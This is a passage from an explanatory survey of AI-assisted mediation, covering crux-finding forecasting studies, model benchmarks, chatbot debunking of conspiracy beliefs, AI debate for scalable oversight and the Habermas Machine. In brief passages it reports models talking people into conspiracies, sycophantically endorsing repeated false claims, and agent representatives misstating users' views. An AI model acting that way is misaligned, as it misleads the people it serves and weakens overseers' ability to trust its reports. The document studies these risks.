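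One explanation for the weak results is that 2030 was too soon. Both groups thought it about 90% likely that AI would surpass humans at nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100. They also gave similar chances of at least one of several very bad outcomes from AI in the next thousand years, 30% for the sceptics and 40% for the concerned group. But the concerned group's median estimate of when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. No question about the next few years could settle much of that difference. The groups also differed in how far they trusted theoretical arguments with many steps, which is a disagreement about how to weigh evidence in general.

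The Forecasting Research Institute argues in its summary of the study that people who disagree a lot are unlikely to have one question that would resolve most of their disagreement, because if they did, they would already disagree less. Ann and Ben's sharp disagreement about the offices shows that this isn't necessarily true. The argument is more plausible for people who have argued about a subject for years and so have had time to notice the obvious cruxes. Two colleagues who have discussed a code of conduct only twice may well have a better chance of finding such a question.

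The ranking of the questions is also uncertain because each side had only eleven people. When Rosenberg and colleagues drew new samples from the same participants, the sceptics' top question beat each of the others about 75% of the time, and the order of many lower-ranked questions was mostly noise.

### Asking people what would change their minds

The institute also tested whether interviews produce better questions than the ones people normally discuss. For *Conditional Trees* (2024), McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues interviewed three superforecasters and 21 experts on AI and existential risk. Each gave a probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, then named events that were at least 10% likely and would shift that estimate substantially. An event could also depend on an earlier one, so the answers formed a tree.

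The researchers turned the interview answers into 75 precise questions, and eight superforecasters estimated how the answer to each would affect their own forecasts. They compared the results for 13 of these questions with those for ten of the most popular AI questions on two forecasting websites. Among questions with answers due by 2030, the interview questions were on average nine times as informative as the website questions (p = 0.025). For later dates the ratio was eleven, but that difference was not statistically significant. The best interview question, about AI causing large-scale deaths and society failing to respond effectively, reached 6.3% of the maximum value of information, compared with 0.3% for the best website question.

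The comparison is somewhat tilted in favour of the interviews, because people on forecasting websites choose questions that interest them and aren't looking for cruxes. It still supports asking people directly what would change their minds instead of starting from widely discussed topics. Most of the people who rated the questions hadn't suggested them, so the advantage didn't depend on interviewees rating their own ideas. The interview method is laborious, so McCaslin and colleagues suggest writing only one or two questions per interview, and possibly using language models to generate or filter them.

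A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary raised a problem with conditional estimates. The experts thought extinction was more than twice as likely if AI caused a serious but limited disaster, yet such a disaster might reduce the risk by frightening governments into acting. Both can be true, because the disaster would be evidence that AI is dangerous even if it made people safer. Rosenberg and colleagues had noticed the same ambiguity in their own study and concluded that most participants were treating the event as evidence rather than as a cause. That is the right reading for a crux, and a facilitator should make it explicit by asking "what would you believe if you learned this?" rather than "what would this cause?"

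### How well models name cruxes

If models could name good cruxes by themselves, they could do much of this work. Three studies from 2026 test parts of that ability, each on a different kind of belief. Reber and colleagues studied a model's own reasoning, with no people involved. Dai and colleagues studied the beliefs of crowds who bet on real events. Chen, Chen and Li, in *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, studied individuals who had said whether a comment changed their view.

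Reber and colleagues compared three ways to find the questions that divide a model's forecasts of the same event:

1. Ask the model in advance, before it has seen any of the forecasts.
2. Pick one finished forecast at random and ask the model for the cruxes in its reasoning.
3. Take many finished forecasts, compare every pair, and ask the model for factual questions on which the two take different sides.

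The third method served as the standard for the other two. It found about 28 distinct cruxes per basketball game, and the cruxes named in advance matched these worse than chance. The same happened with 15 events from the forecasting website Metaculus, where 40% of the groups contained both kinds of crux, compared with 71% when the labels were shuffled at random.

The model could do worse than chance because the baseline comes from shuffling labels on the cruxes the two methods found, not from guessing cruxes at random. The shuffle keeps similar cruxes grouped together and reassigns the labels "predicted" and "actual". If both methods had found the same issues, a group of four similar cruxes would contain both labels about nine times out of ten. In the real data, cruxes were mostly grouped with others of the same label, so the model was consistently naming different issues from those that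 divided its forecasts.

Vagueness explains only part of this. When Reber and colleagues asked for more specific predictions, the shortfall shrank by about a third, but the share of mixed groups stayed at about 17%. The shortfall also appeared with three other families of models, and in games where the forecasts disagreed about the winner. A likely reason is that a model asked in advance lists standard considerations, such as free throws, while a finished forecast depends on whatever detail the forecasting model happened to pick up from a scouting report. In the Metaculus test, the predicting model also lacked the search results used in the forecasts.

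The test counts all cruxes equally, so it can't show whether the model missed the important ones or only minor ones. Reber and colleagues say that nobody has yet repeated the comparison with each crux weighted by its value of information.

CruxBench does measure value, though for a different kind of crux. Dai and colleagues took 293 questions from Polymarket, a website where people bet on events and the price of a bet works as a probability. For each question, a model read up to ten news articles and proposed a smaller question that should have an answer within a given 30-day window. A second model then determined the answer and when it became known. The score uses the KL formula to compare the average market price in the 24 hours before that moment with the average in the 24 hours after.

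Dai and colleagues use logarithms to base 2, so the score is in bits, where one bit is the information in the result of a fair coin toss. On this scale, question C is worth 0.12 bits to Ann. Each question gets only one answer, so a single price movement doesn't give the question's value. The average movement over many questions does estimate their average value, if the prices are well calibrated and the movements come from the answers rather than other news.

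The best of the eight models, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 0.016 bits, about the score for a market moving from 50% to 57.5%. Answers arriving at random moments would have averaged 0.007 bits, like a move from 50% to 55%. Picking the largest movement in each window with hindsight would have given 0.129 bits, like a move from 50% to 71%, but no forecaster could reach that. Only Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 did significantly better than random timing. Scores were closely correlated with general ability, so newer models would probably do better.

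Small differences in wording had large effects on a question's score. After thieves stole jewels from the Louvre, people bet on whether any of the jewels would be returned by the end of the year. Claude proposed asking whether the police would identify or arrest a suspect. DeepSeek's version required an arrest and a charge. The market moved when police arrested two suspects, and Claude's question scored 0.135 bits. The charges followed four days later, when bettors had already taken most of the news into account, so DeepSeek's question scored only 0.002 bits. It is fair to score DeepSeek's question lower if the goal is to get a useful signal as early as possible, but the two questions would have been almost equally good for two people trying to find out why they disagree about the jewels.

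CruxBench also measures value of information for the market as a whole, and a question whose answer would change the market's forecast may not explain why Ann and Ben disagree.

Chen and colleagues came closest to the mediator's problem of knowing what would change a particular person's mind. They used ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion, invite objections and publicly mark any reply that changes their view. They assembled 3,016 pairs of replies, each with one that had changed the poster's view and one that had not. Eight models took the role of the poster, read each reply separately and judged whether it had worked.

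The models were wrong 41% to 46% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. On Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, they scored between 0.079 and 0.178. GPT-5.5 performed best. Some models accepted too many replies and others rejected too many, but they agreed with one another much more than with the people.

The models correctly treated long replies and replies with links as more likely to persuade. But replies that brought in something new persuaded people more often, while the models favoured replies whose wording was close to the original post's. The models also gave too little weight to emotional appeals and too much to signs of credibility. It made no difference whether the post was about facts, values or policy.

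Some of the error may come from the data, since posters may never have read the replies they didn't mark. The models also saw only one post by each person, whereas a mediator can ask questions. Even so, the preference for familiar wording should concern anyone who tests a mediation tool on models playing Ruth and Daniel. A simulated Daniel might accept a crux that repeats his own phrases, when the real Daniel would have responded to a consideration he had never thought of. A model can still easily propose a dozen candidates, but Ruth and Daniel should supply the probabilities used to choose between them.

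## Settling a factual crux with evidence

Ruth and Daniel now agree that their dispute depends on whether a code of conduct improves behaviour when nobody enforces it. Language models can bring them evidence on this question in several ways. The simplest is for one assistant to ask for their reasons and respond with facts. This is quick and specific, but it depends heavily on the assistant being right. Two assistants can also argue opposite sides while Ruth and Daniel judge, so that each can answer the other's false claims. If two assistants have reached different answers, they can instead work together to find where their reasoning diverges, which leaves Ruth and Daniel with less to judge.

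### One assistant answers a person's reasons

The best-known experiment with a single assistant is about conspiracy theories, which many psychologists thought were almost immune to evidence. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, asked Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they found convincing and the evidence for it. GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model, condensed each description into a sentence, and participants rated from 0 to 100 how true they thought it was. The researchers kept those who believed their theory and randomly assigned them to a treatment or control group. In the treatment group, the model was given each person's reasons and rating and told to persuade them that the theory was unsupported. These conversations lasted three rounds, or about eight minutes. The control group discussed something neutral with the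 model, such as whether dogs are better than cats. All participants knew they were talking to an AI.

Belief fell by 16.8 points more in the treatment group than in the control group. In a second study with slightly different wording, the difference was 12.3 points. In the first study, 27% of the treatment group ended up below the midpoint of the scale, compared with 2% of the control group. The researchers asked these participants again after ten days and after two months, and the effect had not faded measurably. The effect was smaller, about 6 points, for people who considered the theory extremely important to their worldview.

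A professional fact-checker examined 128 of the model's claims and rated 127 as true and one as misleading. About one participant in 80 named a conspiracy that really happened, such as MK Ultra, the CIA's secret experiments on human subjects. The model had the same instruction to argue against these, but belief in them did not fall. That is reassuring, although the estimate is very imprecise because the group was so small.

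The exact figures need some caution. In 2026 the journal *Science*, which had published the study, issued an expression of concern, a formal warning to readers. Phelan explains in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* that the published analysis had not screened participants in the way the paper described, and that a coding error had added stray rows to the public data. That September, Costello, Pennycook and Rand released a corrected dataset with 2,044 people in the main analyses, down from 2,190 in the paper. They still find that belief fell by about 20% and that the effect lasted two months. The political scientist Brendan Nyhan told Retraction Watch in *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories* that he and his students had reproduced the result in two independent experiments. The errors therefore seem to have affected the details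 rather than the main finding.

Earlier research on correcting false beliefs relied mostly on fixed texts, as Dollman (2025) notes in *Debunkbot Analysis*, an attempt to replicate the study's results. A fixed text can't answer objections that its writer didn't expect, and people's reasons for a false belief vary widely. In *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*, Rabb, Levontin and colleagues looked at the claims of 112 people who believed that Jewish groups were deliberately changing the population of the United States, and found that 60% of those claims were unique to one participant.

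Antisemitic conspiracy theories are a harder test, because they are often tied to prejudice and identity. Rabb and colleagues recruited 1,224 American adults who endorsed at least one of six such theories. Talking to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, instructed to debunk the theory, reduced belief by 13.1 points compared with a control conversation. Another group had the control conversation and then read a message, without counterevidence, saying that their belief was a conspiracy theory and that such theories are dangerous. The debunking conversation reduced belief by 9.3 points more than this message did, which makes it unlikely that people were just giving the answer they thought the researchers wanted.

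About a month later, roughly half of the change remained by the researchers' main measure. The debunking group's average rating had fallen from 82 to 67 and then risen only to 70, but belief in the control group had also fallen in the meantime. Participants' general opinion of Jews did not change on average. Among the 266 who started with an unfavourable opinion, that opinion improved by about 7 points relative to the control group.

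### What makes the conversation work

*Just the facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2025) tested eight versions of the debunking conversation on 1,297 people. Debunking still worked when participants knew that the model was trying to change their minds, when the researchers asked them to debate it, and when its answers were concise. It also worked when the model offered factual information without otherwise trying to persuade. It failed only when the model tried to persuade people without presenting counterevidence.

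This matters for mediation because the assistant in the original experiment was trying to persuade participants. The information-only version suggests that an assistant can change minds without arguing for a side, although the facts it gave still counted against the participant's theory. An assistant mediating between Ruth and Daniel would need to present the findings that support each of them.

The source of the facts seems to matter less. *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs* (Boissin, Costello and colleagues, 2025) found, in an experiment with 955 people, that the conversations also reduced belief among people who thought they were talking to a human. Appealing to people's values made no significant difference either. *Dialogues on Democracy* (Hopkins, Costello and colleagues, 2026) studied 1,802 Republicans who believed claims of fraud in the 2020 presidential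 election. Some talked to a model that tailored its information to their claims, and others to one that also took account of their values. Both models reduced belief more than simply stating that the claim was wrong.

All this favours a single assistant when it has the facts right. But models can also talk people into conspiracy theories, as Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) found in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*. Someone who doesn't already know the answer may not notice when a model is misleading them.

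### Two assistants argue opposite sides

Debate between AI systems was first proposed as a way to supervise models that know more than their supervisors, in the hope that refuting a lie is easier than telling a convincing one. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi et al., 2023), an early test, had people judge answers to questions about a story that only the debaters could read. With human debaters, the judges were right 84% of the time, compared with 74% when they heard from a single human adviser who might be arguing for the wrong answer. With AI debaters, they were right 78% of the time, no better than the 80% with a single AI adviser. The AI debaters quoted less than half as much of the story as the human debaters and often repeated quotes.

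Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, moved the test to a subject people already had strong opinions about. They recruited 68 people, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half sceptical of them. Participants judged claims that experts had checked against scientific articles, such as whether homemade cloth masks block fewer particles than surgical ones. They gave an answer, heard from one or two copies of GPT-4o over three rounds, asked questions, and answered again. In a debate, one copy argued that the claim was true and the other that it was false. A single adviser argued for a side chosen at random, so it was wrong about half the time.

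People's accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% after a debate but fell from 61.4% to 60.0% after talking to a single adviser. Debate also left their confidence closer to their accuracy. Most of its advantage over a single adviser came from people with mainstream views, who were right 71% of the time after a debate and 56% after hearing one adviser. Sceptics were right 69% of the time after a debate and 64% after hearing one adviser, a difference that could be due to chance.

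The average for single advisers hides a large split. Rahman and colleagues report separately on advisers who agreed and disagreed with a person's first answer, and combining their counts gives these results:

| What people heard | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| Two assistants debating | 63% | 70% |
| One assistant arguing for the right answer | 62% | 84% |
| One assistant arguing for the wrong answer | 61% | 37% |

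A single assistant that argues for the truth therefore helps people more than a debate does. By these figures, the two methods would do equally well if the single assistant were right about 70% of the time. A good model will easily exceed that on questions with well-documented answers, like those about famous conspiracy theories. It may fall short on questions about the effects of unenforced codes, where the research might be thin or contradictory. Debate reduces accuracy somewhat when the single assistant would have been right, but prevents a much larger loss when it would have been wrong.

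### Two assistants look for where they differ

A debater has to defend its assigned answer even after the other side has refuted it. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, remove that requirement. Their method, which draws partly on double crux, starts with two assistants that have independently reached different answers:

1. Each assistant states its answer and its reasoning.
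2. Each reads the other's reasoning and lists every specific point on which they conflict.
3. For each point, it records whether its own argument is stronger, the other's is stronger, or neither is convincing.
4. It keeps its answer or adopts the other's, rewrites its reasoning to include any corrections, and rates its confidence as low, medium or high.
5. The assistants repeat this for up to five rounds and stop as soon as they agree.
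6. A judge reads the final answers and reasoning. If the assistants agree, the judge confirms or overrides their answer. If they don't, the judge decides which argument is stronger.

One question asked for a way to make 24 from the numbers 3, 3, 7 and 7, using each exactly once, and then for the correct intermediate result. Claude Sonnet 4 chose 3/7, because (3 + 3/7) × 7 = 24. GPT-4o chose 6, but the only calculation it gave that equals 24 was 3 × 7 + 3, which leaves out a 7. The crux is whether that calculation uses all four numbers, and even a judge who couldn't have solved the puzzle can check this by counting them.

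Jiang and colleagues tested the method on 620 very difficult multiple-choice questions from the sciences, law, medicine and other fields. They used two pairs of assistants and kept only questions that exactly one assistant in the pair answered correctly. The judges were two much weaker models, which answered about 20% of the questions correctly alone. The judges were right 62.1% of the time after disagreement resolution, compared with 49.2% after a debate and 57.0% after reading separate advice from both assistants. The better assistant in each pair was right 64.6% of the time on its own, so the judges would have done slightly better by always choosing its answer, if they could have identified it.

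The method's main weakness is what Jiang and colleagues call an agreement trap, in which both assistants settle on the wrong answer. Ignoring rare slips by the judge,

accuracy = P(both end up right) + P(they still disagree) × q

where q is the chance that the judge picks the right answer from two. In a debate the assistants always still disagree, so accuracy is just q, which is close to a coin toss for a weak judge. In disagreement resolution, at least 96% of the conversations ended in agreement, so the result depends almost entirely on where the assistants end up. One of the judges, GPT-4o-mini, accepted the agreed answer in 605 of 607 cases. Since its final answers were wrong on about 37% of the questions, more than a third must have ended in an agreement trap. In every one of those, an assistant had started with the right answer and let itself be talked out of it.

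The assistants mostly reported high confidence even when they were wrong. Jiang and colleagues scored confidence by the squared gap between stated confidence and outcome, so lower scores are better. Scores were around 0.1 when an assistant kept or adopted the right answer and around 0.5 when it kept or adopted the wrong one. They also prove that, if β is the score at the end of the conversation, both assistants will be right with a probability of at least 1 − 8β. That guarantee beats a coin toss only if β is below 0.0625, and the measured scores were all higher, so the case for the method rests on the experiment rather than the proof.

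No people served as judges, so it is hard to say how well the method would work for Ruth and Daniel. With stronger models as judges, debate beat disagreement resolution by about three points, and people who know their own workplace may be more like the stronger judges. Models can also be poor stand-ins for people. In Rahman and colleagues' study, models playing people with particular beliefs judged 78.5% of claims correctly after a debate, compared with 70.1% for the real participants.

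A mediation tool could still borrow the list of conflicts. Ruth and Daniel should see that list, including which assistant conceded each point and why, before they see the agreed answer. A third assistant could then argue against the agreement, so that any early concession gets examined.

### When the evidence is not yet in

Sometimes the evidence needed to settle a factual dispute isn't available yet. In *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026) tested whether conversations with a language model could debunk conspiracy theories within days of two attacks, the attempted assassination of Donald Trump in July 2024 and the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. The conversations lowered participants' belief in their own conspiracy theories by about 7 points compared with a control conversation and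 about 6 compared with a list of the known facts. After the attempt on Trump, when almost nothing was known about the gunman's motives, the model relied less on facts and logic than in conversations about older theories. It more often stressed how much was still unknown, asked open questions and recommended credible sources.

Being less certain is reasonable when there is little evidence, but it doesn't settle the question. In the Trump experiment, people became less convinced that there had been a plot without becoming more confident in the official explanation. If Ruth and Daniel both became less sure about unenforced codes, they would still have to decide whether to adopt one.

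An assistant should then help them agree on a test or a forecast, with a date. In one variant of their experiment, Jiang and colleagues told the assistants to say when evidence was insufficient and to propose what would settle the question. Ann and Ben can easily choose a day next year and check how many of the offices opposite the café have tenants. Ruth and Daniel may have to produce their own evidence. If their organisation has two similar offices, one could adopt an unenforced code for six months while both count complaints about behaviour.

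Before the trial starts, the assistant should get them to write down:

- what they will count, and who will do the counting
- the date on which they will look at the result
- how likely each of them thinks it is that complaints will fall further in the office with the code, and by how much
- what each of them will believe about codes after either result

The last item stops them from explaining the result away afterwards. A trial in two offices is weak evidence, because one new manager could change the number of complaints, so they may decide in advance that the result should change their views only a little. A code might also encourage people to report things they used to ignore, so complaints could go up even as behaviour improves. They can agree much more easily on how to treat that possibility before either of them knows whom it would help. If the decision can't wait, they could adopt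 the code for everyone with an expiry date, although they would lose the comparison between offices.

### When a change of mind is unreliable

People sometimes concede an argument because they can't keep up with it. In the 2024 experiment, the model's replies often ran to hundreds of words, with headings and lists. Concise replies also worked, so length doesn't explain the average effect, but Daniel might still concede after ten points only because he has no answer to the last seven. The assistant should deal with one reason at a time, then ask him which finding changed his mind and which of his reasons it answers. If he can only say that there seemed to be a lot of evidence, he probably conceded because there was too much to answer.

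A citation also gives little protection. Rahman and colleagues gave their assistants relevant references and told them to cite properly. When an assistant argued for a false claim to someone who had started with the right answer, the person still switched to the wrong answer about half the time. A real source may also not support the claim attached to it. For example, the assistant might cite a study of codes that managers strictly enforced as evidence about codes that nobody enforces. The assistant should show the relevant passage beside each claim, and a separate assistant should check whether the passage supports it. Ruth and Daniel should read the one or two most important sources themselves.

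The assistant can also give way to repetition. *AI chatbots can flip-flop on false claims when users keep repeating them* (Hedrih, 2026) describes a study in which researchers kept repeating a false statement to seven models. The most resistant model endorsed it in 0.08% of its replies and the least resistant in 12.3%, and some models went back and forth unpredictably. In a mediation, this would favor whichever person was more stubborn. A clear warning sign is that the assistant's account of the evidence changes without new evidence, or that Ruth and Daniel get different accounts in separate conversations.

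If both accept the answer but neither changes their mind about the code, the question was not a crux. The assistant should then ask again for their reasons, which may not be about facts.

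## When the disagreement is about values or interests

Evidence won't settle the dispute if Daniel's real objection is that an employer has no business telling adults how to behave, and Ruth thinks colleagues owe one another a shared standard. A study can show how much a code would improve behaviour, but not how much improvement would justify the intrusion.

A mediator can still help the parties write a common-ground statement, a text meant to win agreement from people with different views. It can also help each of them see more clearly what they value and where those values conflict. If someone's interests are the real obstacle, it can help the parties strike a bargain.

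Bargains work when people differ in how much they care about each issue. Suppose Ruth and Daniel have to decide whether to adopt a code and which of them will handle staff complaints, which somebody must do either way. A mediator privately asks each of them to divide 100 points between the two questions. Ruth gives 80 to having a code and 20 to avoiding the complaints. Daniel gives 30 to not having a code and 70 to avoiding the complaints. If they adopt the code and Ruth handles the complaints, she gets 80 points and he gets 70. Tossing a coin for each question would give each of them 50 on average.

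The AI mediator in Bergen and Kraus's study estimated such priorities better than professionals did, so models may be good at spotting trades. But each person has a reason to exaggerate. And if Daniel really does object on principle, an offer to handle the complaints for him may look like a bribe.

### How the Habermas Machine works

The best-tested tool for writing common-ground statements is Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine. Its name comes from Jürgen Habermas, a philosopher who argued that people deliberating under ideal conditions would come to agree. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, describe a procedure for groups of about five, whose members never talk to each other directly. One question takes about 15 minutes:

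1. Each person privately writes a short opinion, usually with reasons.
2. A language model reads all the opinions and writes 16 candidate group statements.
3. A second model, called a reward model, reads each person's opinion and predicts how that person would rank the candidates.
4. The system treats the predicted rankings as votes and picks a winner. It runs this simulated election several times to produce several statements.
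5. The participants rank those statements themselves, and a real election under the same rules picks one.
6. Each person privately criticises the winning statement. The system writes new statements that take the criticisms into account, and the participants vote again.
7. Everyone chooses between the first winner and the revised one.

Both models were versions of Chinchilla, an older DeepMind language model. The researchers trained the first on group statements that earlier participants had rated highly, and the second on those participants' rankings.

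To see how the election works, suppose that Ruth, Daniel and their colleague Tom have submitted their opinions, and that the model has written only three candidates:

- A: We should adopt a code of conduct so that everybody knows what we expect.
- B: We should write down a few expectations about how we treat one another, and leave the rest to personal judgement.
- C: We should not adopt a code, because adults can judge for themselves how to behave.

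The reward model predicts these rankings:

| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | A | B | C |
| Daniel | C | B | A |
| Tom | B | A | C |

Counting only first choices would give a three-way tie. The Habermas Machine uses the Schulze method, which compares the statements in pairs. Daniel and Tom prefer B to A, and Ruth and Tom prefer B to C, so B wins the election by winning both comparisons two votes to one. In larger groups, there may be no statement that beats all the others, because A can beat B while B beats C and C beats A. If that happens with three statements, the Schulze method in effect ignores the narrowest win.

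The method also works when several candidates are nearly the same, as may happen when a model writes them. Two versions of B could split the vote in a count of first choices, but each would still beat A and C in pairwise comparisons.

The result depends on how accurate the predictions are. If the reward model wrongly predicted that Tom would rank A first and B second, A would beat both of the others and win. People can correct such errors in the later stages. Daniel might also complain that "a few expectations" could grow into a rulebook, and a revised statement could limit the list to five.

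### What the 2024 experiments found

In the research, 5,734 people in the United Kingdom discussed questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. In 75 of the groups, one randomly chosen member acted as a human mediator. These mediators received some training and were promised a bonus for writing the statement their group liked best. Participants preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time and the human's 44%. The machine wrote longer statements, but people still endorsed them more strongly after the researchers allowed for length.

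The human mediators were not professionals, so the comparison doesn't show whether the machine is better than an experienced mediator. Outside raters found the machine's statements clearer and more informative than the human ones. Their ratings did not differ significantly on how fairly the statements summarised the opinions or whether they included the minority's view.

The criticisms improved the statements. Participants preferred the revised version to the first about two-thirds of the time. People might favour whatever they read last, so the researchers also compared revisions that used the criticisms with revisions that ignored them. Groups ranked those that used the criticisms higher.

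Groups also ended up less divided. Tessler and colleagues measured this by the gap between the percentage of members who agreed with a position and the percentage who disagreed, so a group split four to one scored 60. The gap grew by about eight points on average, equivalent to one person joining the majority in one of every five groups. In one set of groups, the share with unanimous agreement or disagreement rose from 23% to 39%. The gap did not change when participants only read each other's opinions, without a mediator. The benefit may come from mediation in general, because groups seemed to converge similarly in rounds where they preferred the human's statement.

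To check how the machine treated minorities, the researchers used another model to place every opinion and statement on a line from "disagree" to "agree". They then estimated how much each side's opinions had contributed to the group statement. Minorities made up 29% of their groups on average, and their opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the first statements, in proportion to their size. After the criticisms, that weight rose to 0.36.

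People's views still shifted more often towards the majority, which grew in 29% to 32% of rounds, while the minority grew in 20% to 26%. A minority can therefore get more than its share of the text and still lose members. The researchers checked for signs that the machine was pushing people, but found no link between how many majority-leaning statements people saw and how far they moved towards the majority.

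Two hundred people chosen to represent the British population then used the machine in an online citizens' assembly. The share who wanted fewer people in prison rose from 60% to 75%, while opinions on Brexit did not change. The machine does not check facts, and the assembly heard no expert witnesses, so a group could agree on a statement that is based on a factual error.

### Developments since 2024

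In January 2026, several of the same researchers reviewed what the machine would need before anyone used it for real public decisions, and concluded that the approach is promising but far from ready (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026, *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*). The reward model may be less accurate for people who write in non-standard English, who could then lose influence as Tom did. Participants might also misstate their views to pull the statement in their direction, and nobody knows how sincere people would be if the outcome mattered to them.

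Group size is another problem, since a statement that must please thousands of people could end up short and bland. One proposal is to divide 1,000 residents into 100 tables of ten, find common ground at each table, and then combine the results in groups of ten. Residents could also inspect the statement at each level, but this method has not yet been tried. A more speculative proposal is to use AI mediation to negotiate the wording of laws or international agreements.

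*HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes a public website of the same name where AI agents take part in discussions in place of people. Each user's agent interviews them and keeps notes on their views. At intervals the user sets, the agent joins any discussion for which it judges its notes sufficient. It writes an opinion for the user, ranks the candidate statements and can add one of its own. The site applies the Schulze method to the rankings to pick a winning statement, which can change whenever an agent joins or a user edits something. By May 2026, the site had 159 agents, 140 discussions and 2,404 opinions.

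The agents' opinions look suspiciously alike. On a measure of similarity where 1 is the closest possible match, opinions that agents wrote on their own scored 0.745 on average, compared with 0.649 for those written after an interview on the topic. In one discussion, 36 of 54 opinions began with the same phrase. Only 33 opinions came from topic interviews, and Low and colleagues can't isolate the cause. But the agents may be filling gaps in their notes with whatever the underlying model tends to write. Users can correct their agents, yet only 8 of the 91 who had submitted an opinion through an agent hosted on the site revised one. Some of the others may have been satisfied with their agents' opinions, but many probably never looked at them.

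Low and colleagues also compared ten ways of producing the final statement, using two language models as judges. Habermolt's own method was the best at representing the participants, but the judges gave its statements only 2.2 and 1.5 out of 5 for being specific enough to act on. Statements from a single model told to be specific scored 3.9 and 2.9. The judges disagreed about whether these specific statements represented participants' views better than standard ones did. One judge favoured the specific statement in 26% of clear-cut comparisons, and the other in 87%. We therefore don't know how much agreement a group has to give up to get a usable statement.

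AI representatives may also agree too easily. Shao (2026) gave AI agents the initial answers of people in 100 groups that had discussed a logic puzzle (*Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task*). Depending on the comparison, the AI groups reached full consensus 34 to 44 percentage points more often than the human groups. People may hold out longer over values than over a puzzle, so an agent that gives way easily could misrepresent Daniel even more in a dispute about values.

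### Keeping the disagreement in view

Some researchers think common ground is the wrong goal for certain disputes. Hohnen-Ford and colleagues designed CONSIDER for what they call radical moral disagreements, such as those over abortion, in which coherent sets of values support opposite conclusions and there may be no principled middle position. They also doubt that moving towards the middle is a good measure of success, because people with moderate views can still be hostile to each other. They want users to understand their own values better. They follow the philosopher John Stuart Mill, who argued that an opposing view may be right or partly right, or may at least help people understand why they hold their own.

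After a user confirms the summary of their position, a separate model writes a profile of an opponent, including their core values, the commitments they would not give up and their main reason for rejecting the user's view. Another model then argues from that profile, asks questions and tries to separate factual disagreements from conflicts of values. Fixing the profile in advance makes it harder for the opponent to drift towards agreeing with the user or merely reverse the user's words. Finally, the user gets a report on where the two positions agree, where they differ and where they might agree on points that did not come up.

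Daniel's opponent might argue that junior staff need written rules because they can't easily confront a manager who mistreats them. Daniel might then realise that he objects to rules about people's private lives but not to rules about how managers treat staff. He would still oppose the code Ruth has in mind, but they would know much better which parts of it they disagree about. CONSIDER argues against whoever is using it, so Ruth would need a session too for the process to be fair to both of them.

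Sixteen experts tried the prototype in February 2026. The risks they discussed included users becoming more entrenched, treating the conversation as a contest, or adopting the model's account of their values as their own. Nobody has yet tested whether the prototype clarifies anyone's values.

The evidence is better for a gentler approach, in which the AI only asks questions. In *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (Li, Qian and colleagues, 2026), 1,173 Americans discussed a policy, such as police use of live facial recognition, in groups of three. Beforehand, some spent seven minutes with a chatbot that asked what they thought, what they knew and what they were only assuming, and how an opponent might reason. Others answered similar questions in writing without a chatbot, and a third set watched an unrelated video.

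Discussions scored 0.31 standard deviations higher for quality after the chatbot than after the video, and 0.27 higher than after the written questions. These effects are fairly small, and they came from groups whose members disagreed. People who had used the chatbot also reported more empathy for the other side. The same language model ran the chatbot and scored the discussions, although Li and colleagues checked its scores against a second model and against human ratings of 108 messages. A mediator could ask Ruth and Daniel such questions before either of them sees a draft statement.

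### When a statement hides the crux

Ruth and Daniel might both sign statement B while Ruth assumes that its "few expectations" cover swearing and Daniel assumes that they don't. They would have the same argument again the first time somebody swore. Zaghouani (2026), in *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs*, reports similar objections from critics of the Habermas Machine, who think optimising for agreement can produce a shallow consensus that ignores conflicts of values. One of them, Volpe, adds that Habermas himself did not think deliberation should be organised around reaching consensus.

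Supporters reply that a common-ground statement can include a disagreement instead of covering it up, in the form "The group agrees on X, but disagrees on Y" (Tessler et al., 2026). That answers the objection in principle, but the machine selects whatever it predicts people will endorse, and the procedure doesn't require it to mention Y.

Another reply is that vagueness doesn't seem to win people over. Dong, Thorburn and colleagues (2026), in *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text*, measure how ambiguous a statement is by asking people whether it would allow each of a set of specific cases. If x is their average judgement, from 0 for "forbidden" to 1 for "allowed", then

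disagreement on a case = 4 × x × (1 − x)

If Ruth thinks statement B would allow swearing at work and Daniel thinks B would forbid it, x is 0.5 and the score is 1, the maximum. If they agree, the score is 0. A statement's ambiguity is its average score over all the cases.

Dong and colleagues applied this to statements from the 2024 experiments, for groups that had started out divided. More ambiguous statements got fewer "strongly agree" ratings and more "slightly agree" and neutral ones, while the share of people who disagreed changed little. This is fairly weak evidence against the suspicion that the Habermas Machine gets its results by being vague, because language models stood in for the people judging the cases, and in the one test against real people the two sets of scores correlated at only 0.48. Michiel Bakker, one of the researchers, also helped build the Habermas Machine. Even if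 vague statements are no more popular, a popular statement can still hide the point on which the disagreement depends.

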